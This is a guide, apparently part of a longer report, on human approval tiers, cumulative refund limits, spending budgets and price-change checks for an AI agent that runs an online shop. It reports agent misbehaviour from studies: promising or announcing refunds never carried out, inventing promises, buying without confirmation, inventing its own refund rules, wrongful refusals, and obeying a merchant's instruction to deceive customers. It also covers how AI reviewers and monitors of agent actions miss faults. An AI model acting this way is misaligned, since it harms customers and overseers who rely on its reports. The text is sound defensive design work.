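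| Change the tags on all 4,000 products | Approval, as one request | One wrong instruction would reach the whole catalogue |
| Cancel an unshipped order at the buyer's request | Low-risk | The buyer can order again |
| Refund $20 to the original payment method | Low-risk | Review would save $0.20 and cost $1 |
| Refund $150 to the original payment method | Approval | Review would save $1.50 and cost $1 |
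| Refund to a card that didn't pay for the order | Never | The money may be impossible to recover, and a reviewer can't tell whose card it is |
| Change a price | Approval | Customers can buy before anyone corrects a mistake |
| Order $2,000 of stock that the supplier won't take back | Approval | Review would save up to $20 and cost $1 |
| Publish a new product page | Approval | Every shopper can see it and rely on its claims |

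The $150 refund only just qualifies for review. Counting the false rejections from the earlier example would raise the cost of a review to $2.47 and put the refund in the low-risk tier. The owner may still prefer to review refunds of this size until the shop has better figures.

The workload is manageable. If an ordinary day brings eight refunds over $100, six price changes, four supplier orders, three product pages and one bulk edit, the staff have 22 requests to review. Reviewing them takes 44 minutes of the four hours available.

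### Where the obvious tier is wrong

A price change is riskier than it looks. The agent can restore the old price in a second, but orders already placed at the wrong price still stand. Suppose the agent means to cut the parka to $84 and enters $8.40. If eight customers buy one before morning, the shop receives $604.80 less than it intended. With the same p and q, a $1 review of the change would save about $6.

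An automatic check for reversibility could make the same mistake. The system in *POLAR* (2026) refuses a change when it can't find a complete series of steps to undo it. Such a check would probably pass the parka's new price, since re-entering the old price exactly restores the product record. The merchant has to consider what customers may have done in the meantime.

A bulk edit goes wrong for a different reason, which is that all its changes follow from one instruction. If a wrong tag costs the shop 50 cents in missed sales, reviewing a single correction saves half a cent on average. But if the agent misunderstands an instruction to correct 4,000 tags, all of them may be wrong, a loss of $2,000. Reviewing the instruction as a single request costs $1 and saves $20 on average.

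The reviewer needs to see both the instruction and a random sample of the changes. If the instruction is wrong for every product, a few examples will show it. If it's wrong for 2% of them, a sample of 50 has about a 64% chance of including at least one bad change, and the reviewer still has to notice it.

The rule that allows single corrections also needs a daily maximum, say 50. Otherwise the agent could make all 4,000 edits one at a time without asking. Tallam describes the same problem with an agent asked to clean up a calendar. The agent is allowed to cancel any one meeting, but the cancellations together wreck the person's week. Tallam proposes judging the plan by its total effect, and getting a person's approval if it would cancel more than a set number of meetings.

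Errors may also spread from one unreviewed action to the next. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) includes this effect in a simple cost model. When the expected harm from one action is a third of the cost of reviewing it, the cheapest arrangement in the model still reviews about a fifth of actions. The exact share depends on assumed parameters, but the result is a reason to spot-check low-risk actions that individually fail the break-even test.

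Reading data changes nothing in the shop, which is a reason to put it in the analysis tier, but its risk may also depend on which data the agent can reach. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) uses a keyword system that puts 920 read-only tools in its low-risk tier, including those that give access to financial data. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) also ranks actions mainly by reversibility, but adds a separate adjustment for the data an agent can reach, which can considerably raise the assessed risk of a read-only agent.

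An agent with the whole customer list in its working memory may include part of it in a reply to a shopper. Human approval is a weak protection because the reviewer would have to approve access before knowing what the agent will do with the list. A hard limit that lets the agent open only the current customer's orders during a chat, after that customer has proved who they are, works better.

### Fixed rules or a model's score

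A fixed rule compares facts that the software already has, such as the amount of a refund and the card that paid. It takes little compute and gives the same answer every time. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) reports a test of such rules on the airline and retail tasks in τ²-bench. When agents broke the policy, enforcing it improved compliance without reducing the share of tasks they completed. But a consistent rule can still be wrong, as *ToolGuardian* (2026) points out. A rule that allows refunds up to 100 without checking the currency will make the same mistake every time.

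Fixed rules also can't judge whether a product description is misleading. A second AI model can try, by reading the proposed action and scoring its risk or comparing it with written rules. In *Decision Models as Policy Gates for Coding Agents*, Beno (2026) tested models on 2,643 invented actions by programming agents, using 28 rules. All 23 models in one comparison found more violations when given examples of what each rule did and didn't cover. With the examples, one of them, Jev 1.14, found 98.2% of violations, up from 89.3%, and needlessly interrupted 4.8% of 252 harmless actions, down from 30.6%.

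For a shop whose agent takes 1,000 harmless actions a day, that would mean 48 unnecessary reviews instead of 306. The staff can handle only 120. Beno works for Agent Approve, a vendor in this field, and nobody has shown that the figures apply to shops. Still, writing down a few borderline examples for each rule takes little effort, and human reviewers would probably find them useful too.

Other results are less encouraging. *Tail-risk-aware Agent Safety* (2026) compares seven guards on AgentDojo, a set of simulated attacks on agents, using the older model GPT-4o. Each guard flagged more than a third of the harmless cases. One missed only 5% of the risky cases but flagged 90% of the harmless ones.

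Such results also depend on the assumed cost of a mistake. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) reports one experiment in which the cheapest policy was to send every action to a person. The paper attributes this to its assumption that missing a forbidden action costs 50 times as much as a false alarm. A merchant who scores actions with a model still has to estimate L and c.

The evidence behind these schemes varies:

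| Scheme | Basis for sorting | Evidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Huang and Zhou | Never, allow, then ask | Proposal with four descriptive case studies |
| Tallam | Economic effect and whether the shop can compensate for it | Proposal; tests of the core software, but none with a live agent |
| Lonkar | Expected loss | Mathematical argument, no data |
| *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* | Twelve classes of action | Proposal |
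| *Do I Need the Cloud?* | Tool and the values filled in | Labels for research, not a security standard |
| *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* | Written rules | Test on simulated customer service |
| *POLAR* | Whether the agent can undo the action | Test on simulated customer service; comparative results only for the version that blocks actions |
| Beno | A model's reading of written rules | Test on invented actions by programming agents |
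| *Tail-risk-aware Agent Safety* | Risk score | Test on simulated attacks |
| *Oversight Has a Capacity* | Cost of missed dangers and of false alarms | Experiments on a single set of 125 actions |

None of these tests took place in a working shop, so the invented shop uses fixed rules to forbid or allow actions. A model can only send allowed actions to a person, and can't release actions that the rules hold back. If the model misses a bad refund, the shop is no worse off than with the rules alone. If it raises too many false alarms, the staff will see the queue grow and can switch the model off.

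## Setting limits on refunds, credits and spending

In the hypothetical shop, the agent can issue a $20 refund on its own but needs a person's approval for a $150 refund. Even a small refund can be wrong. It may go to someone else's card, cover an item that the policy excludes, or be the third refund on the same order.

### A refund step by step

*trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026) sets out a written refund procedure for a simulated online shop. The agent verifies the customer, looks up the order, reads the policy for that item, confirms eligibility, refunds exactly the authorised amount and sends a truthful reply. If the order isn't eligible, it passes the case to a person. The table adds a likely error and a control for each step.

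| Step | Likely error | Control |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Identify the customer | Refunds a stranger's order | Hard limit: the agent can open only the verified customer's orders |
| Find the order | Refunds an order twice | Hard limit: total refunds can't exceed what the customer paid |
| Read the policy for that item | Applies a 60-day return window to an item with 14 days | Software finds the rule by product number; staff later check a sample |
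| Confirm eligibility | Skips the check | Hard limit: the refund tool won't pay without a passed check |
| Refund the authorised amount | Ignores a restocking fee or picks the wrong card | Hard limit on amount and payment method; approval above a threshold |
| Report to the customer | Announces a refund that failed | Later check of the message against the payment record |

Approval should come after the eligibility check and before the payment, because the reviewer has no confirmed amount to judge until the check is done. DeepL, which sells an agent for office work, describes an optional pause at about this point, where a person sees a summary before the agent proceeds.

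The agent also shouldn't promise anything before then. In a case from *When Should Service Agents Reconsider?* (2026), a customer returning two orders wanted each refund sent to the other order's payment method, but would accept the original methods if the policy required them. The agent agreed to try the swap and then announced that it had processed the return. A version of the agent with an extra check before the payment told the customer that each refund had to go to the original payment method. Blocking an action works better when the agent learns why. In the gift card case from *LedgerAgent*, the agent received the reason, corrected the refund and completed the return.

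There is some evidence for building these checks into the tools. Cao (2026), in *Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation*, compared the simulated retail and airline desks in τ²-bench. The retail tools contain 32 checks on what the agent enters, and after most changes an order can't be changed again. The airline tools leave the agent to judge eligibility for cancellation and compensation. Both written policies had gaps, but the gaps affected 7 of 50 airline tasks and none of the 114 retail tasks. The airline's rules are also more complicated, so the comparison can't show how much of the difference is due to the tools.

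### A correct refund with a missing check

Suppose a customer returns a $60 lamp within the 30 days allowed, and the agent refunds $60 without checking eligibility. The amount is right, and the customer gets the same message as if the agent had checked. But the agent would also refund a lamp bought last year. If 36 of the shop's 40 daily requests are eligible, an agent that approves every request without checking will still be right 90% of the time.

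Mohammadi tested whether an AI reviewer notices such faults. The refund tool in the simulation pays whether or not the agent has checked eligibility, as Mohammadi says a real payment interface would. Mohammadi used a fixed script to produce 100 correct runs, then made 300 faulty runs, 50 for each of six faults, by changing one step of a correct run. Two reviewers used the same small model, Qwen2.5 with 14 billion parameters. One saw only the request and the final reply, while the other saw every step and had instructions to check each one.

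| Fault | Flagged from the reply alone | Flagged by checking each step |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Looked up the order again instead of reading the policy | 34% | 100% |
| Looked up the policy for an invented product | 34% | 100% |
| Skipped the eligibility check | 74% | 100% |
| Refunded an unauthorised amount | 76% | 100% |
| Stopped before finishing | 100% | 96% |
| Added an invented promise to the reply | 50% | 18% |
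| No fault (100 runs) | 33% | 0% |

The reviewer flagged 74% of the runs with skipped checks, but it hadn't detected the skipped checks themselves. The first four faults don't change the reply, so a faulty run looked identical to the correct run it was based on, and the reviewer gave both the same verdict. It flagged 13 of 17 correct full-price refunds, so it also flagged many faulty ones. Anyone testing a reviewer should therefore include the correct version of each faulty case. A person who approves refunds from a one-line summary also can't detect faults that leave the summary unchanged, however careful they are.

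The reviewer that checked the steps didn't always check the reply. It caught an invented €10 voucher all 8 times, but caught the other three invented promises, such as a replacement supposedly on its way, in only 1 of 42 runs.

A simple program with eight fixed rules also caught every skipped check and raised no false alarms on the correct runs. A merchant who can set the refund tool to require a passed check doesn't need a reviewer to catch skipped checks.

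The detection figures probably won't carry over to a real shop. Mohammadi planted the faults one at a time at a single simulated desk. When the same model handled 60 requests itself, the program flagged 13 runs, all because the agent had stopped too early. The step-checking reviewer caught only 6 of those 13.

### Limits per refund, order, customer and day

A limit of $100 per refund still lets an agent refund more than $100 on one order in several smaller amounts. For example, a customer with a $200 order of crockery might report a broken plate on Monday, a cracked bowl on Wednesday and a missing jug on Friday. If the agent refunds $60 each time, every refund is under the limit, and the shop pays out $180 without anyone looking at the order.

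The payment system may not stop repeated refunds on the same charge. According to Chargebee's *gateway.transaction_processing.refund_limit_exceeded*, a refund fails if it exceeds the amount not yet refunded. On a $200 charge, that rule would allow three $60 refunds and block a fourth, because only $20 would remain.

The shop needs limits that add refunds up:

| What the software counts | Limit for the agent acting alone | Beyond the limit |
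| --- | --- | --- |
| One refund | $100 | Approval |
| All refunds on one order | $100 | Approval; the software blocks anything above the price paid |
| All refunds to one customer in 30 days | $150 | Approval |
| All the agent's refunds in one day | $2,000 | Approval for every further refund that day |

Under the order limit, Wednesday's refund waits for approval because it would bring the total to $120, and the reviewer sees both claims together. The customer limit catches the same pattern spread over three orders. It works only if the shop recognises the customer, because otherwise somebody with three email addresses gets three allowances.

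The daily limit mainly guards against the agent's own mistakes. If the agent misread an instruction and began refunding all 500 of the day's orders at $60 each, the shop could lose $30,000 without exceeding the limit for any one order or customer. The daily limit would stop the agent after 33 refunds, or $1,980. It will also hold legitimate refunds on some days, such as when a courier loses a van full of parcels, which is a reason to send refunds over the limit for approval instead of rejecting them. The software also has to count refunds still awaiting payment, or several requests arriving together could each appear to fit within the limit.

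The totals should also include credits and free replacements. Commslayer's *New AI agent actions* describes a refund action with a maximum percentage, a maximum amount, a daily limit and a switch for store credit. Resending an order for free is a separate action. A merchant using both should check whether free replacements count toward the refund limits.

Cumulative limits are easy to forget. In the Shopify forum post *What guardrails are truly essential for safe autonomous refunds up to $200*, a developer asking for advice proposed capping each action at $200 or the order's value, pausing the agent after repeated errors and keeping a receipt for every action. The proposal did not include a cap on the total across several refunds.

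### How the threshold changes the workload

The next table shows how the limit per refund changes the workload if the 40 daily requests are ten for $15, twelve for $40, ten for $75, six for $150 and two for $300. The expected cost is $1 per review plus the losses from wrong refunds, assuming that 2% of refunds are wrong, reviewers stop half of the wrong ones they review, and each wrong refund that goes through loses its full amount.

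| Agent refunds alone up to | Requests sent to staff | Staff time | Refunded without approval | Expected cost a day |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $0 | 40 | 80 minutes | $0 | $68.80 |
| $25 | 30 | 60 minutes | $150 | $60.30 |
| $50 | 18 | 36 minutes | $630 | $53.10 |
| $100 | 8 | 16 minutes | $1,380 | $50.60 |
| $200 | 2 | 4 minutes | $2,280 | $53.60 |
| No limit | 0 | 0 minutes | $2,880 | $57.60 |

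The cheapest limit is $100, which matches the break-even formula, but any limit from $50 to $200 costs at most $3 a day more, so the exact figure matters less than the error rate. If 10% of refunds were wrong, the cheapest limit in the table would be $25, so a merchant who doesn't yet know the error rate should start low.

The table doesn't account for how customers react to the limit. Some customers will discover that claims under $100 go through quickly. If refunds of $90 to $100 become more common after the shop sets the limit, staff should review a sample of them.

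### Thresholds in support and payment manuals

The guide for Fin, a customer service agent, gives $100 as an example of a refund threshold. When a customer reports a damaged item, Fin retrieves the order, uses code to check the return window and asks for a description or photo. If the amount is below the threshold, Fin issues the refund once it confirms the damage. Above the threshold, it collects the information and hands the whole case to a person.

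*Workflows*, from the payment company Stripe, gives a much lower figure for a different purpose. In its example, the software automatically refunds charges under $15 after an early fraud warning and can email a team member about larger ones. Both this figure and the earlier one illustrate how to fill in a setting, so neither is evidence about the right limit for a shop.

Stripe can also require a second person to approve refunds above a chosen amount. According to Stripe's *Set up two-party approvals*, a rule can combine the amount with a condition on who started the action. A shop could therefore set a higher approval threshold for staff than for the agent.

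Some thresholds only trigger a confirmation prompt. In *Refund over amount purchased*, a thread on Amazon's seller forum, a seller quotes support instructions for a refund form that displays a maximum. If the seller enters more than the price and shipping combined, a pop-up requires confirmation. That may make a person reconsider, but an agent operating the form could just confirm, so the pop-up isn't a hard limit.

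To review refunds later, a merchant needs a record of why each one was made. Intercom's *Handle Shopify refunds and compensation without leaving the Inbox* (2026) describes a log of refunds made by staff, which gives each refund a reason from a standard list and which the merchant can filter and export. Recording the agent's refunds in the same format would let the merchant compare them with those made by staff.

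### How well current agents follow refund rules

The most recent results are from *An Alignment Benchmark for Enterprise Agents on Era by Eon* (Sadon, Gruenbaum and colleagues, 2026). The researchers gave 19 models ordinary business requests in simulated companies, while software blocked and recorded every change the agents attempted. Each model attempted all 41 tasks three times. Six of the tasks concern refunds and orders. In one, a customer demands a refund far above the small credit the agent may offer. In another, a customer's comment claims that staff have already agreed to a full refund and a discount.

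GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol had no violations in their 18 refund and order runs. Claude Opus 5.5 had 12, even though its overall violation rate of 22% was among the lowest. Opus 5.5 did better than Astra on tasks involving confidential fields and planted documents, with violations in 3 of 36 runs compared with 12 of 36. For a merchant choosing a model to handle refunds, refund results are therefore a better guide than the overall ranking.

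By the rule of thumb from the previous section, a model with a perfect score in 18 independent runs could still have a true violation rate of about 17%, and these runs repeat just six tasks. The violations are things agents said or attempted, so they can't be converted into dollars lost. Sadon and colleagues built the benchmark on their own commercial product, and they note that it doesn't show how the models behave when a person approves each action.

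Some violations start with the merchant's instructions. In one task, the merchant tells the agent never to say that the shop denied a refund, but to say that Finance is reviewing it. Nobody has sent Finance anything, so an agent that obeys deceives the customer. In a related task, an employee says that Finance approved a refund on a call that morning, but no record of the approval exists. The refund tool should accept only a recorded approval.

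A simple success rate can leave out a lot. In *Beyond Task Completion*, Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026) reexamined runs on τ-bench, the predecessor of τ²-bench. They counted a success only if the agent had also followed the policy, described it accurately, reported data and actions truthfully, and respected the customer's wishes and questions.

| Model | Retail success, original score | Retail success with correct procedure |
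| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 | 79% | 58% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 61% | 27% |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 68% | 16% |

Newer models may do better. GPT-5 judged whether each run, including its own, had followed the correct procedure, and people confirmed 89% of a random sample of 150 judgments. In the airline tasks, which Cao and colleagues examined by hand, GPT-5 repeatedly promised an action after the customer had agreed to it, then did not call the tool to carry it out. A customer who is told that a refund is coming may wait a week before complaining, so the later check should also look for promised refunds with no matching payment.

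### When the agent wrongly refuses

The limits above only restrict money going out. A wrong refusal moves no money and never reaches the approval queue, yet it can cost more than a wrong refund. If the agent wrongly refuses two of the 40 daily requests, the shop loses $60 a day at the $30 per refusal assumed earlier. With the $100 limit, the expected daily loss from refunds the agent issues without approval is $27.60.

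Unclear policies can cause agents to make the same refusal repeatedly. The airline policy that Cao examined offers compensation after the agent has confirmed the facts and changed or cancelled the booking. The models took the change or cancellation to be a requirement and withheld the compensation, while the benchmark's answer key granted it. Only 1 of 24 runs on two such tasks succeeded. A shop could create the same confusion by promising a refund "after confirming the damage and returning the item", which doesn't make clear whether a customer must send back a broken $12 mug. Adding a sentence that says when a return is required would resolve this.

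An agent with a memory may also invent its own rules. *MemEvoBench* (2026) includes a scenario in which an agent turns a forum claim about dishonest customers into a rule that customers who have sent back more than 15% of their orders must return an item to get a refund. In another, the agent starts approving small claims without investigating them. These scenarios don't show how common the problem is, but they are a good reason to let only the merchant change refund rules.

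Several tasks in the Era benchmark had a version in which the requested action was proper, and Sadon and colleagues recorded only seven wrongful refusals across all models. A shop can therefore keep its precautions against wrongful refusals modest. The agent may refuse alone under a fixed rule, for example when the return window has expired, and a person decides the other cases. Staff can also read five refusals a day, which takes ten minutes.

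### Supplier orders and advertising budgets

A supplier order can commit the shop to spending weeks before payment is due, so a limit based on the bank balance can catch overspending too late. Suppose the shop has a monthly stock budget of $10,000, has paid suppliers $4,000 and owes $5,000 for orders already placed. The agent then proposes another $2,000 order. This would appear to fit the budget if the software added it only to past payments, for a total of $6,000, but including the money already owed brings the total to $11,000, which is over budget. The software should reserve the money when the shop places an order and release it only if the supplier accepts a cancellation.

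In *Think Before You Act*, Bandara, Gore and colleagues (2026) set out written rules for agents that supply supermarkets. The ordering agent can draft orders but can't submit them without a check, the agents may contact only verified suppliers, and orders above $10,000 need human approval. In one example, the agent stops a $45,000 order, which a manager then approves. But another rule requires human confirmation of every purchase order, so the $10,000 threshold adds little. Bandara and colleagues argue that agents comply more reliably when the agents themselves reason about the rules. They support this with four scenarios, and acknowledge that the same agent can reach different decisions on different runs, so software that adds up commitments is a safer way to enforce a spending limit.

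Agents can also commit a shop to prices and terms when they negotiate with suppliers. Modern Retail's *AI is now doing parts of merchants’ jobs, managing products and vendors* (2026) describes Duvo.ai, whose agent tells suppliers whether the retailer accepts their proposed prices. Its chief executive says that a person takes over if a supplier becomes angry or rejects too many offers. A supplier whose excessive price is accepted will do neither, so the merchant also needs a maximum price for each product. The article reports a claim by another AI vendor, Pactum, that Walmart used its bots to extend payment terms across thousands of suppliers. Both accounts come from the companies selling the agents, and the article gives no error rates.

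Payment approval comes even later. Stripe can require approval for payouts and outbound payments made with an access key marked as an agent's. This could stop money from going to a fraudulent account, but it won't cancel an order that the supplier has already shipped.

The agent's own confidence is a poor reason to skip approval. In *Preference Is Not Permission*, Shimizu, HtaungKham and Fan (2026) tested 16 models that buy things for shoppers and asked 15 people how far the agents should go without confirmation. The models bought more readily than those people would have allowed, even after reporting that product information was missing. The result may not fully apply to agents that run shops, because the models were told that stopping at a recommendation left the task unfinished, and buying shoes differs from ordering stock. Still, the merchant can make the software refuse any supplier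 order that doesn't include all three of a written quote, the stock on hand and the recent rate of sale.

Raising an advertising campaign's budget from $50 to $80 a day adds $900 over 30 days, so the approval request should show the cost up to the campaign's end date. The software should reject a campaign that has no end date. Small budget changes can go in the low-risk tier if a hard monthly limit applies, because the shop can still stop future spending. At $80 a day, a mistake that staff discover the next morning costs at most about $80. A new campaign needs approval. The agent can pause a campaign without approval, but staff should check the next day that it hasn't paused the advertisement that brings in most of the orders.

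## Approving price changes and promotions

A price change needs tighter control than a refund because one instruction can reprice thousands of products, and any shopper can buy at the new prices immediately. Software can check each new price against fixed limits before a person sees the request. The approver can then focus on questions the limits don't cover, such as whether to cut the price at all.

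### How one wrong rule spreads

In May 2010 the discount site 6pm.com lost more than $1.6 million overnight. Consumerist's *Zappos Eats $1.6 Million In Pricing Snafu* (2010) reprints an explanation from Tony Hsieh, the chief executive of 6pm.com's parent company, Zappos. A pricing engine set prices from rules that employees entered, and they needed almost a programmer's skill to do it. Someone left a few symbols out of a new rule, and the engine capped every product sold only on 6pm.com at $49.95. The Register's *Zappos.com's little sister loses $1.6m in pricing cockup* (2010) reports that the mistake lasted from midnight to about 6 a.m., which works out to a loss of roughly $267,000 an hour. Products that already cost less than $49.95 kept their prices, so an employee who checked only a few of those would have seen nothing wrong.

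The owner can give an agent a rule in plain words. This removes the difficulty Hsieh described, but it also makes it easier to enter a wrong rule.

On 12 December 2014, between 7 and 8 p.m., RepricerExpress, a tool that adjusts sellers' prices to keep them competitive, cut some prices to a penny for many shops on Amazon's British site. Channel 4 News' *Online sellers badly hit after Amazon 1p glitch* (2014) reports that the games retailer Go2Games shipped £10,990.78 worth of goods for £146.59. Another seller had about 1,600 orders before anyone alerted him, according to MCV's *Amazon sellers hit by 1p sales glitch*, and a third sold 59 phones to one customer for a penny each. Amazon said it cancelled the vast majority of orders, but sellers couldn't cancel those Amazon had already marked as dispatched. The loss figures come mostly from the sellers.

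The cause is less certain than in the 6pm.com case. Fortune's *Businesses livid as software glitch causes their stock to sell* (2014) blames a self-reinforcing loop of price cuts and reports that some sellers lost up to $30,000. On the same day, Channel 4 News reported that the cause was still unclear.

Two pricing programs can push prices down in a loop if each has instructions to undercut the other. One lowers a $10 toy to $9.99, the other lowers its price to $9.98, and they continue until one reaches a minimum price. If an agent cuts a price by 1% every ten minutes, the price falls by about 30% in six hours, even though no single cut looks alarming.

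A correct rule can also produce a wrong price from bad data. In *Possible Pricing Error*, a thread on Amazon's seller forum, one seller says Amazon sent false shipping charges to repricing tools. According to the seller, their tool subtracted the charge from the product price, so £6 items sold more than 300 times at 67p. The account is unverified, but it shows why a price limit shouldn't rely on the same data as the price.

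### Seven checks in order

The invented shop runs these checks on every price change. The settings are illustrative.

| Check | Setting | Error it can stop |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Minimum margin | 20% of the price | Selling below cost, as Project Vend's agent did |
| 2. Minimum and maximum price | Set by the owner for the 300 best sellers | A wrong cost in the shop's records |
| 3. Largest change | 20% per step, 25% in seven days | A misplaced decimal; a loop of small cuts |
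| 4. Largest batch | 200 products a day | A rule that reaches the whole catalogue |
| 5. Discount combinations | The lowest price a shopper can pay must pass checks 1 and 2 | Two offers that are safe only separately |
| 6. Release to a few products | Ten products for two hours | A price that looks different in the live shop |
| 7. Automatic return | Five orders in an hour for those ten products | An error that shoppers find before the staff do |

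The first five are hard limits, so a change that fails one of them never reaches the approver. The last two apply after approval.

To pass the minimum-margin check, a price must be at least the unit cost divided by (1 − the minimum margin). With a 20% minimum margin, a lamp that costs the shop $28 must sell for at least $28 ÷ 0.8 = $35. The unit cost should include shipping and payment fees, or the shop can lose money on a sale that passes the check.

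The weekly limit in the third check measures a cut from the highest price of the past seven days, and an increase from the lowest. If it measured each change only from the previous price, the loop of 1% cuts would never reach the limit.

Discount codes need their own check because they leave the product's listed price unchanged. Suppose the lamp sells for $49.90. A 10% newsletter code lowers what the shopper pays to $44.91, and a 25% weekend offer lowers it to $37.43. Both amounts are above the $35 minimum, but a shopper who combines the two pays $33.68. The software has to calculate the lowest total that checkout would accept, counting offers the agent didn't create.

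A promotion, like an advertising campaign, needs an end date, and the approver should check for it in the saved draft. *Anthropic Open-Sourced Its Commerce Agents*, an informal report on 42 test scenarios, describes campaign drafts that lacked dates the agent had clearly supplied. An approver who read only the agent's message would have thought the drafts included the dates.

Those tests used a blueprint for shop agents that Anthropic published for other companies to adapt. According to Anthropic's *Commerce agent*, its software checks the largest price move and the depth of a promotion twice: when the agent proposes a change and again when the change takes effect. The second check matters if requests have been waiting. Suppose two requests each cut an $80 coat by 15%, and a reviewer accepts both. If the software saved them as percentages, the first lowers the price to $68 and the second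 to $57.80. Saving the final price avoids this, since both requests would then set the coat to $68. (A merchant who adopts the blueprint has to maintain it, because Anthropic offers it without support, according to Anthropic's *Claude for commerce*.)

The limits will also block some good decisions, such as the parka's 30% cut in the February clearance. To allow these, the owner can open a clearance with a named list of products, an end date and a limit of 40% below the regular price. The agent may propose prices within the clearance but can't open one or add products to it.

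### What a small shop can learn from a staged release

The invented shop sells too little to test new prices on a few products and watch the sales, as a large retailer can. With 500 orders a day across 4,000 products, and one product per order, the average product sells once every eight days. Ten average products would bring in about 0.1 orders in two hours, so a two-hour trial with no orders would be almost no evidence of whether the prices are right.

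An employee therefore has to open the ten products' pages in the live shop and put one or two in a basket to see the final total, which takes a few minutes. The ten should include the cheapest and most expensive products in the batch, one that comes in several sizes and one that is already on sale.

A sudden rush of orders, however, can indicate a pricing error. Five orders in an hour for those ten products would be almost a hundred times the usual rate. The software then restores the old prices, holds the new orders before dispatch and alerts the staff. A successful promotion will sometimes trigger the same response, for instance just after the newsletter goes out. The shop then loses some discounted sales until a person confirms the prices, but this usually costs less than letting an error run all night.

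Software can restore old prices only if it saved them immediately before the change. Onycto Labs advertises that its Shopify app, *Safe Bulk Price Editor* (2026), does this, shows a preview and can undo recent bulk updates. RepricerExpress used the prices its clients had originally imported, perhaps because it had no others. At 11:08 p.m., three hours after the error ended, it told clients that it was restoring those prices, and the work continued into Saturday morning. A seller who had changed prices since the import may have had to correct them again.

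### A misplaced decimal in 200 prices

An agent imports a supplier's new price list of 200 household products and reads every amount with the decimal point one place too far to the left. A lamp's price falls from $49.90 to $4.99, and its recorded cost from $28.00 to $2.80.

The margin is still 44%, as it was before the import, so the first check passes. The lamp isn't among the 300 best sellers, so the owner never set a minimum price for it. But the new price is 90% lower than the old one, so the 20% limit stops the change. This check needs only the old price, which the shop has for every product.

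Without the limit, the error could remain in the shop for eleven hours overnight. If all 200 products normally cost $49.90 and sold at the average rate, about 11 customers would buy one, and the shop would receive about $500 less than it should. But a 90% discount attracts attention, and at twenty times the normal rate of sale, the shortfall would exceed $10,000.

When one price change fails the check, the software should hold the whole batch. In the 6pm.com error, which capped prices at $49.95, a 20% limit on price cuts would have stopped the change for any product that cost more than about $62. A $60 pair of shoes would have passed, because its price fell by only 17%. If the software had rejected only the changes that failed, the faulty rule would still have cut the price of everything between $49.95 and about $62.

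The limit doesn't check whether the agent chose the right products. If the owner asks for 15% off winter blankets and the agent discounts 200 summer ones, every price is still within the limit. Every bulk request should include the owner's instruction and a sample of the changes so that the approver can catch this mistake.

### Two cuts of 15%

A coat costs the shop $40 and sells for $80. The agent proposes cutting the price by 15% to $68, and the owner accepts. Nine days later, the agent proposes another 15% cut, to $57.80. It accurately cites slow sales as the reason, with only 16 coats sold in 30 days.

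Two 15% price cuts made nine days apart are each within the 20% limit for one step, but together they lower the price by 27.75% (0.85 × 0.85 = 0.7225). If both had been made within a week, the 25% limit would have stopped the second. After nine days, the highest price in the past seven days is $68, the price after the first cut, so the software measures a cut of 15% and lets the request through to the approver.

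Shazal and Koen (2026), in *A guide to the anatomy of effective commerce agents*, written for Anthropic, recommend testing each limit against the state a change would produce, so that repeated requests can't add up past a cap. For prices, this works only if the software measures each change from a fixed earlier price. If it measures from the current price instead, several cuts can each pass the test and together exceed the cap.

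A request that said "$68 to $57.80, slow seller" would give the approver little reason to object. These lines would:

| Line in the request | What the approver sees |
| --- | --- |
| Proposed change | $68 to $57.80, a cut of 15% |
| Price before the first cut | $80, nine days ago |
| Total change | A cut of 27.75% |
| Profit per coat | $17.80, compared with $28 now and $40 before the first cut |
| Sales since the last change | 9 in nine days, compared with 3 in the nine days before |
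| Stock | 25 coats |

The sales line undermines the agent's reason for a second cut. Most of the 30 days came before the first cut, which has tripled sales. The shop made $252 in profit from the nine coats it sold at $68, more than twice the $120 it made from the three at $80. At $57.80, it would have to sell 15 coats in nine days to make more profit than it does now. The remaining stock will probably sell in under four weeks at $68, so the approver should reject the second cut.

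The profit line matters because a price cut comes entirely out of profit. The two cuts reduce the price by 27.75% but the profit per coat by 55.5%.

Low stock can also be a reason not to discount. Shazal and Koen describe a merchant who asks whether there is enough stock to cover a 15% markdown. They say the right response is to prepare the markdown with a stock projection attached. If the shop had only five coats left, the markdown could sell them all before the next cold week, when customers would have paid $68.

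As long as the minimum price remains a hard limit, showing the approver the total is better than lengthening the weekly window to 30 days and blocking the second cut automatically. The automatic block would also stop many ordinary end-of-season markdowns, which usually deepen in steps.

### Reviewing finished pages and recording corrections

Adobe's merchandising team uses agents for pricing at a much larger scale, keeping pricing and promotional pages current in more than 90 countries and 30 languages. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), the team built an agent process that creates and verifies these pages, and engineers review the finished changes. An automated check screens the agent's steps, so nobody has to approve each one.

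Reviewing the finished page suits price changes because it shows what the customer would see, while a single step, such as editing one file, may show nothing about the price. Checking every page is still difficult because one product sold in 90 countries can have 90 prices, and few engineers can read 30 languages. The software would need to flag unusual cases for the reviewer, such as a deeper discount in one country than elsewhere. Anthropic, which sells the tool Adobe uses, does not report how many pricing errors the engineers caught or how many reached customers.

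Walmart has a system that could help find such cases. It identifies products that should share a price, but doesn't set the price itself. *Lines and Ladders* (Chunduri, Kumar B and colleagues, 2026) describes otherwise identical bicycles priced at $238 and $199 because of their colour, and a mirror whose size was mistyped by a tenth of an inch, which led to a $7.50 price gap. AI agents read product descriptions and pictures and group equivalent products into a "line" with a single price. Lines that differ only in size or quantity form a "ladder", in which a larger pack should cost less per unit.

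The system is designed to group products conservatively, because a wrong grouping could spread a price change to unrelated products. For example, merchants might group eleven Prego sauces together, while the system groups only the four identical Alfredo sauces. Compared with merchants' own groupings of food and household products, its groups had an average precision of 98% and recall of 75%, meaning that almost everything it put together belonged together, but it missed about a quarter of what the merchants had grouped. Among 1,000 other products, experts accepted 80% of its placements without edits, ranging from 61% for duffel bags to 100% for bean bags.

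When merchants correct a grouping, the software records the correction and sorts it by cause. A missing product attribute leads to a new search for attributes, and a misread value leads to new instructions for the model that reads the listings. If the merchant made a business decision, such as pricing all of a brand's soft drinks alike, the software saves it for later runs. Chunduri and colleagues haven't yet established whether the stored corrections make the system agree with merchants more over time.

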